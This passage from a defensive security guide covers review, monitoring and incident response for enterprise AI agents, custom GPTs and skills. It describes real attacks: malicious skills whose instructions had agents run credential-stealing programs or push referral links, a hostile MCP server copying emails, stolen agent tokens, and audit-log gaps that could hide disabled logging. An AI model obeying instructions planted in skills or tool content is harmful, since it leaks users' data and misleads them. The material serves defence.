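A builder can change a custom GPT after a workspace owner approves it, and OpenAI doesn't say that a change ends the approval. The owner would need the builder to agree to announce changes, or would have to repeat the tests regularly.

Public plugins have more protection. Each new version of a skill goes through its own checks and review, and OpenAI scans a plugin's MCP server every day. A new tool stays unavailable until it is approved. If the scan flags a change to an existing tool, ChatGPT keeps using the approved description while OpenAI holds the update.

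This should catch many attempts to put a harmful instruction in a tool's description. It offers less protection if the server's operator leaves the description alone and changes how the server handles data. For example, a currency converter could start keeping a copy of every request, and the next scan would find the same description. The customer then has to rely on a contract, trust the operator, or limit the fields sent to the tool so that they contain little worth keeping.

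An agent can also become riskier when nobody edits it. A new file may appear in a folder that it reads, or new people may join a group that can use it. An organisation should review an agent again after any of these events:

- someone changes its instructions, skills, scripts or files
- it gains a tool, a permission or a new destination for data
- it starts using a different account
- more people can use it, or it moves to a new place such as a Slack channel
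- its owner leaves, or control of an outside service passes to another company
- the platform changes the model or moves the agent to a new product

Not every change needs a full review. If correcting a typo requires all seven steps, people will stop reporting changes. A reviewer who has kept a copy of the approved version can compare it with the new one and repeat only the steps the change affects.

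### Moving an expenses GPT to a plugin

Suppose a company has a custom GPT that answers questions about travel expenses. The GPT has instructions, four knowledge files and an action that gets exchange rates from an outside server. The company wants to replace the GPT with a plugin before custom GPTs disappear on 11 December.

The finance officer who built the GPT has left, so it now belongs to a workspace owner who has never used it. Before the migration, the company makes the current head of expenses responsible for the new plugin. OpenAI allows either a GPT's creator or a workspace administrator to migrate it if the workspace has the required access. Before migrating the GPT, the team saves a copy of its instructions and files and records the action's settings.

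The new owner reads the instructions and finds an old line telling the GPT to email each completed claim to the finance officer. The line had no effect before, because a GPT with an action can't also use apps and this one had no way to send email. But the migrated skill can run in an ordinary chat where the user may have connected Gmail, and ChatGPT might then try to follow the instruction and send the claim to a former employee's address. The owner deletes the line. One of the four files lists managers' private spending limits, so the owner removes that too.

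The owner doesn't move the action to the plugin. A developer could rebuild it as a tool that receives only a currency and a date, but the company sets its own exchange rates once a month, so the owner puts them in a reference file instead. The plugin then needs no outside server.

The owner tests the plugin with invented receipts, each with a different marker. One tester connects Gmail, sets ChatGPT to ask before every action, and checks that the plugin never tries to send anything. The tester also asks about an unrelated medical bill to see whether the skill runs when it shouldn't.

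The owner first shares the plugin with three people in finance. Sharing it more widely needs some care because it contains only a skill. OpenAI says that once an administrator enables a skills-only plugin for a workspace, other eligible members can still use it even if their role shows it as disabled. The plugin no longer contains anything confidential, so the company lets all staff install it. The company does not install it automatically for everyone, because many employees never claim expenses.

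The owner writes down that a change to the skill, a new connection, or a new owner is a reason for another review. The monthly exchange-rate update needs just a quick check that the new file contains only exchange rates.

The sales team used a supplier's public GPT and has now received an email with a ZIP file that is supposed to replace it. The team has never seen the old GPT's instructions, so it should treat the ZIP file as new software, even if the GPT never caused trouble.

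A reviewer first calls the supplier on a known number to confirm that it sent the file, then unpacks the file without installing the plugin or running anything in it. The skill and reference files are usually readable text. The configuration files list any MCP servers, including local ones that would run on the user's computer. A developer should read the scripts and look for lifecycle hooks, which run code automatically at set points while the assistant works.

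OpenAI doesn't accept plugins with lifecycle hooks in the public directory. It tells developers who need hooks to distribute the plugin for manual installation in the Codex desktop app, so a hook isn't proof of bad intent. However, a ZIP file can contain code that OpenAI would have rejected from the directory.

Permission to upload plugins is off by default in Enterprise workspaces, and it makes sense to give it only to people who can do this review. If the supplier's plugin is also in the public directory, the sales team should install that version and discard the ZIP file. Otherwise, the reviewer should keep the file that passed and upload that copy, because a later attachment with the same name may have different contents.

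## Detecting misuse and responding to it

Most of the leaks described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own accounts. Criminals have also used agents and skills to steal data, though mostly in simpler ways.

### What attackers have done outside research

The largest confirmed theft involved Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reported that attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to export records from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 to 18 August 2025. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop. Two security companies, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, confirmed losing business contacts and details of support cases, according to RH-ISAC's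 *Salesloft Drift AI Abused for Further Attacks on Salesforce Environments*.

Drift held a standing login for each customer, and whoever had the tokens could use those logins directly. The attackers therefore didn't need to mislead a model or write a hostile instruction. The case is strong evidence of the danger of leaving tokens with an agent's supplier, but we can learn little from it about prompt injection.

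On 17 September 2025, a developer released a harmful version of postmark-mcp, an MCP server that lets AI assistants send email. The package imitated a genuine tool of the same name (The Hacker News, 2025). The harmful version copied every email, including password resets and invoices, to the developer's own server. The security company Koi, which found the code, put downloads at 1,500 a week. The developer later deleted the package. Nobody has published a count of the people whose emails it copied.

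A larger campaign followed in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a nearly identical name. The copy's skills were harmless when they appeared on the skills.sh marketplace on 5 July. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that had the user's agent download and run a program for stealing passwords and keys. The skills ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day.

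The same attacker also put two harmful packages on PyPI, a long-established catalogue of Python software. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills stayed up for 22 days and were installed more than 1.7 million times. That total combines several related skills, so the number of people affected could be far smaller. Zenity Labs saw the program collect credentials on its test machines but doesn't know how many real victims it had.

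Attackers have also used hidden instructions to steer advice. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called money-radar on ClawHub that claimed to compare banks and brokers. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and to use the referral links in it. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the installed skill, and could earn commission on advice that users thought was neutral.

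Malicious skills were much more common on ClawHub in early 2026 than in broader studies of skill registries. Koi counted 341 when the marketplace had 2,857 skills (12%) and 824 when it had just over 10,700 (about 8%), compared with 0.16% in the study of 98,380 skills. A few large campaigns probably explain much of the difference. *MalSkillBench* found that such campaigns dominated its ClawHub sample and that most attacks adapted familiar software abuse to skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 35 of the 82 skills with a harmless cover story mainly stole credentials, and another 34 installed malware.

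No public report seems to confirm that anyone stole users' data through a custom GPT. The security company Doppel wrote in an undated article that nobody had confirmed a custom GPT sending users to a phishing page or distributing malware. Shen and colleagues found malicious domains on GPTs' store pages, and security companies had labelled 33 of them as phishing, but that doesn't show that anyone lost data. Thefts through GPTs may be rare, but they are also harder to find than thefts through public skills, because outsiders can read a public skill but not a GPT's instructions.

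### "No evidence" of an attack

The Hacker News wrote that there was no evidence that anyone had maliciously exploited the flaw that let ChatGPT leak data through name lookups. The original report, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel in the Code Execution Runtime* (2026), doesn't say whether anyone had. Neither account explains who looked for attacks, which records they searched or how far back those records went.

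The value of such a statement depends on how likely investigators were to notice an attack. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that criminals used the flaw. If investigators would have noticed 20% of attacks, hearing that they found nothing should lower the estimate to about 8%. If they would have noticed 95%, it should fall to about 0.6%.

Customers couldn't see lookups from ChatGPT's container, so the lack of reports from them is weak evidence that no exploitation occurred. OpenAI could have searched its own records, if it kept them. When vendors say they found no exploitation, it would help if they also published the period and the signals they checked.

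### OpenAI's and Microsoft's records

Organisations on eligible ChatGPT plans, including Enterprise and Edu, can get records of their agents from OpenAI's Compliance Platform. OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes permanent logs of events and a separate set of queries that return the current state. An investigator needs both, because an attacker might change an agent's instructions and later change them back. A query would then return the restored instructions, but the log should still contain both edits.

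For workspace agents, OpenAI says customers can get:

- the full configuration of every agent and a record of every change to it
- the start, completion or failure of each run, along with the messages the agent wrote
- requests to connected apps, and how the agent signed in to them
- changes to schedules and other triggers
- every time the agent read, saved or deleted a memory

Other logs record when people link or unlink apps in ChatGPT, according to documentation from Elastic, whose software collects and searches the records. OpenAI may deliver the same event twice, so an investigator should count unique event IDs to avoid mistaking one email for two.

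A company should start exporting these logs before anything goes wrong. *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, Fivetran's guide to its own export tool, warns that the tool can fetch only the last 30 days of several logs, including the workspace agent log. If a company first exports its logs six weeks after a bad edit, the record of that edit may be missing.

Customers of Microsoft's security software, Defender, can search a table of agents and their settings. Microsoft published ready-made queries for the ten common misconfigurations it described in February, such as agents that run with their builder's credentials. These queries find risky settings whether or not anyone has exploited them. A team can detect changes by saving the results each day and comparing them with the previous day's.

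Teams that saved the February queries should check that they still work. Microsoft says a newer table, AgentsInfo, replaces the one those queries search and covers agents in Agent 365, the company's system for managing agents. One of its fields shows whether an agent is available to everyone or only to certain groups or people. Microsoft also planned to replace its older Copilot Studio alerts after 1 July 2026 with equivalents that use Agent 365's logs, so teams should check that they are receiving the new ones.

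### Changes that Copilot Studio didn't log

Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) shows why logs are worth testing. In August 2025, the researchers created an agent, changed its sign-in and conversation-logging settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, then searched Microsoft's audit log. According to Microsoft's documentation, all four changes should have appeared there, but none did.

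An attacker with editing rights could have removed the agent's sign-in requirement, turned off its detailed conversation log and published it. Anyone with the link could then have questioned the agent anonymously. Microsoft's separate record of Copilot conversations would not have included these exchanges either, because it covers only people who sign in. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated the gap but did not report an attacker using it.

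Microsoft rated the problem "Important" and fixed it by 5 October, and the researchers confirmed that all four events were appearing. By 13 November, two had become unreliable again. They record changes to sign-in and to conversation logging, the two changes an attacker would most want to hide. Microsoft worked on another fix but said on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog was still seeing it when it published on 10 March.

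OpenAI has had a similar failure in the audit logs of its API Platform, which developers use to build on its models. A wrong setting during a migration in November 2025 caused some events to disappear, and a second fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this. According to OpenAI's account, it learned of the loss from a customer and began its response on 19 February 2026. The incident shows that audit logs can lose events for months before anyone notices, though the logs involved were not those for workspace agents.

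Customers can repeat Datadog's test with little effort by changing each important setting on a harmless agent once a month and checking that the event arrives. They can also save a daily copy of every agent's configuration and compare the copies, which can reveal a change even if its event is missing.

### Signs worth an alert

A few kinds of change deserve an alert because they can give an attacker more data or a new way to send it out.

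| Sign | What an attacker could gain | What to check first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone changes the instructions or a skill | Influence over every later conversation that uses them | The difference from the approved version |
| The agent gets a new connection or contacts a new domain | A way to send data out | Who owns the destination, and whose account receives the data |
| More people can use the agent | More people to take data from, or easier access to the agent's files | Whether the new users may see everything the agent can open |
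| The agent switches to an agent-owned account | The same access for everyone who uses it | Whose login it is, and what that login can open |
| Someone turns off sign-in or logging | Anonymous use and fewer records | Whether the agent's owner asked for the change |
| A computer looks up unfamiliar domain names | A possible hidden channel | Which program made the lookups, and who controls the domain |

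Most of these changes will be innocent. For example, a builder who adds a workspace agent to Slack could set off two alerts, one for the switch to shared accounts and one for the wider audience. Both would still be worth checking.

Too many alerts would make the important ones easy to miss. If a company has 200 agents and builders edit each one twice a month, alerting on every edit would produce 400 alerts a month. The company could instead send immediate alerts for all edits to the ten agents that handle payroll, contracts or medical information. For the other 190, it could send immediate alerts only for new destinations, shared accounts and disabled sign-in, and put the remaining edits in a weekly list.

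Unit 42 recommends comparing every outside connection a skill makes with the skill's documentation. A PDF converter that contacts an undocumented server deserves attention even if its instructions look harmless.

### From a bad edit to suspension

OpenAI's logs take time to arrive. OpenAI collects events in windows of roughly ten minutes and says that 99% appear in the log within 30 minutes. Suppose an agent has 60 conversations an hour, someone adds a harmful instruction at 10:00, and the log entry takes the full 30 minutes to appear. If the company's software checks for new entries every ten minutes, it could miss the change until 10:40, after about 40 conversations with the altered agent.

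| Time | What happens | Conversations since the edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | An editor publishes the harmful instruction | 0 |
| 10:30 | The edit appears in OpenAI's log | 30 |
| 10:40 | The company's software fetches the entry and sends an alert | 40 |
| 11:00 | A reviewer opens the alert | 60 |
| 11:10 | The reviewer confirms the problem and suspends the agent | 70 |

Most entries should arrive sooner than this, but one in a hundred may arrive later. The company controls more of the delay than OpenAI does, since 40 of the 70 conversations happen after the entry is available. If the edit happens at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody reads alerts until 9:00 on Monday, the agent would have had 315 conversations in those 63 hours, even at five an hour.

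Software could suspend the agent automatically at 10:40, because OpenAI lets administrators unpublish agents through its API. That would prevent 30 of the 70 conversations but would interrupt honest builders. Automatic suspension therefore makes most sense for a few kinds of change to sensitive agents, such as adding a new outside destination. Requiring approval before an edit goes live could prevent all 70 conversations, if the reviewer recognises the problem.

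The delay matters less for an instruction that applies only to contracts. If one conversation in 150 involves a contract, the 70 conversations would include about 0.5 contract conversations on average, so a same-day response has a good chance of preventing any theft.

### Attacks that the agent's log can miss

Some attacks leave nothing suspicious in the customer's record of the agent, even if every logged event arrives correctly.

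| Attack | Why the agent's log may look normal | Where else to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden channel in the vendor's systems | The customer doesn't receive the vendor's network records | Only the vendor can check |
| A hostile MCP server, such as postmark-mcp | The log records a normal request to send an email, but the server makes the extra copy | Records from the email service, or the server's code |
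| A stolen token | The attacker contacts the connected service directly, without using the agent | The connected service's logs |
| A skill that runs on the user's computer | The theft can happen outside anything the agent's vendor records | The computer and the company's network logs |
| An employee using a public agent from a personal account | The company's workspace has no record of the conversation | Often nowhere |

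Drift's customers could investigate because Salesforce kept its own logs. The attackers deleted the jobs they had used to run their searches, but this did not affect the logs. Larsen and colleagues advised customers to check them for unusual activity by the account that connected Drift to Salesforce.

Theft by a local skill can be much harder to reconstruct. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites a demonstration by the security company Mitiga in which a skill took an entire codebase over four user interactions and left the audit log empty. The transfer can use the same network connections as the agent's ordinary work. Skills can also read passwords from environment variables (settings a program keeps in memory) without leaving a record of a file being opened.

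Network logs offered a better chance of detecting the Paperclip campaign. The program deleted itself after running, but it first had to send the stolen credentials to the attacker's server. Once Zenity Labs had published that server's address, companies that kept records of outgoing connections could search them for it.

### What to do after an alert

Once a reviewer thinks an agent may be leaking data, the first aim is to stop it without destroying the evidence.

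1. **Suspend the agent.** Unpublish it rather than deleting it. Microsoft lets administrators quarantine Copilot Studio agents. Check that any schedules and Slack connections have stopped too.
2. **Preserve its versions and logs.** Save the current instructions, files, memory and settings, then export the logs before the oldest entries become unavailable. Do the same for the services the agent could reach.
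3. **Revoke its tokens.** Suspending an agent doesn't disable a token that someone has already copied. If someone is using the token now, revoke it immediately and save the evidence at the same time.
4. **Find every user and run since the change.** Count from the harmful edit, not from the first complaint. If the date is unclear, go back to the last version that somebody reviewed.
5. **Restore or delete the agent.** Restore a clean version of an altered agent and remove the attacker's editing rights. Delete a hostile builder's agent once the evidence is safe. For a misled agent, remove the planted text from its source before turning the agent back on.
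6. **Check memory and copied agents.** Delete any planted memories. Builders can duplicate workspace agents, so search the other agents' configurations for the same instruction, server or file.
7. **Notify those affected.** Tell them which data may have left and what they should do.

Revoking the agent's own tokens may not be enough. The people who attacked Drift's customers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys to other services. A company whose records are stolen this way has to search the same records and replace any passwords and keys it finds, or the attackers can return through an account unrelated to the agent.

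If a skill ran a malicious program, Zenity Labs advises treating both the agent and the computer as compromised, and replacing every credential they could reach if the company can't rule out that the program ran. The hosting companies removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain in other collections and on users' computers.

Someone who used an outsider's GPT has fewer options. They can save the conversation, disconnect any apps they linked for the GPT, change any password they typed into it, and report it to OpenAI.

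### Telling the people affected

The Drift case shows why a first notice may need correcting. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft told customers about a security issue on 20 August and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but did not tell them that attackers had stolen tokens. Google publicly warned of the theft six days later. On 28 August, Google widened its advice to cover every token stored in Drift, after finding that the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Customers who had replaced only the Salesforce connection then had to replace their other tokens too.

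A useful early notice includes what is known, what is still uncertain and which passwords or connections to replace now. Waiting until all the facts are known gives an attacker more time to use the data.

The law may also set a deadline for reporting a breach. Article 33 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) requires an organisation to report a personal data breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The organisation doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. A supplier that handles personal data for the organisation must tell the organisation about a breach without undue delay.

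Nights and weekends count, so an organisation that becomes aware of a breach at 16:00 on a Friday has until 16:00 on Monday to report it. The report should describe the breach, its likely consequences and the response, and give approximate numbers of people and records affected where possible. The organisation can send these details in stages, so it shouldn't wait until it has traced every run of the agent.

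Under Article 34, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay if the breach is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. There are exceptions, for example if encryption makes the data unreadable to whoever took it.

The UK GDPR's definition of a breach includes unauthorised access, so a breach can occur without an attacker. If an HR agent shows colleagues a salary folder they have no right to see, the company has to assess that as a possible breach. Other countries have different reporting deadlines and thresholds, and a company whose agent serves people in several countries may have to report the same incident more than once.
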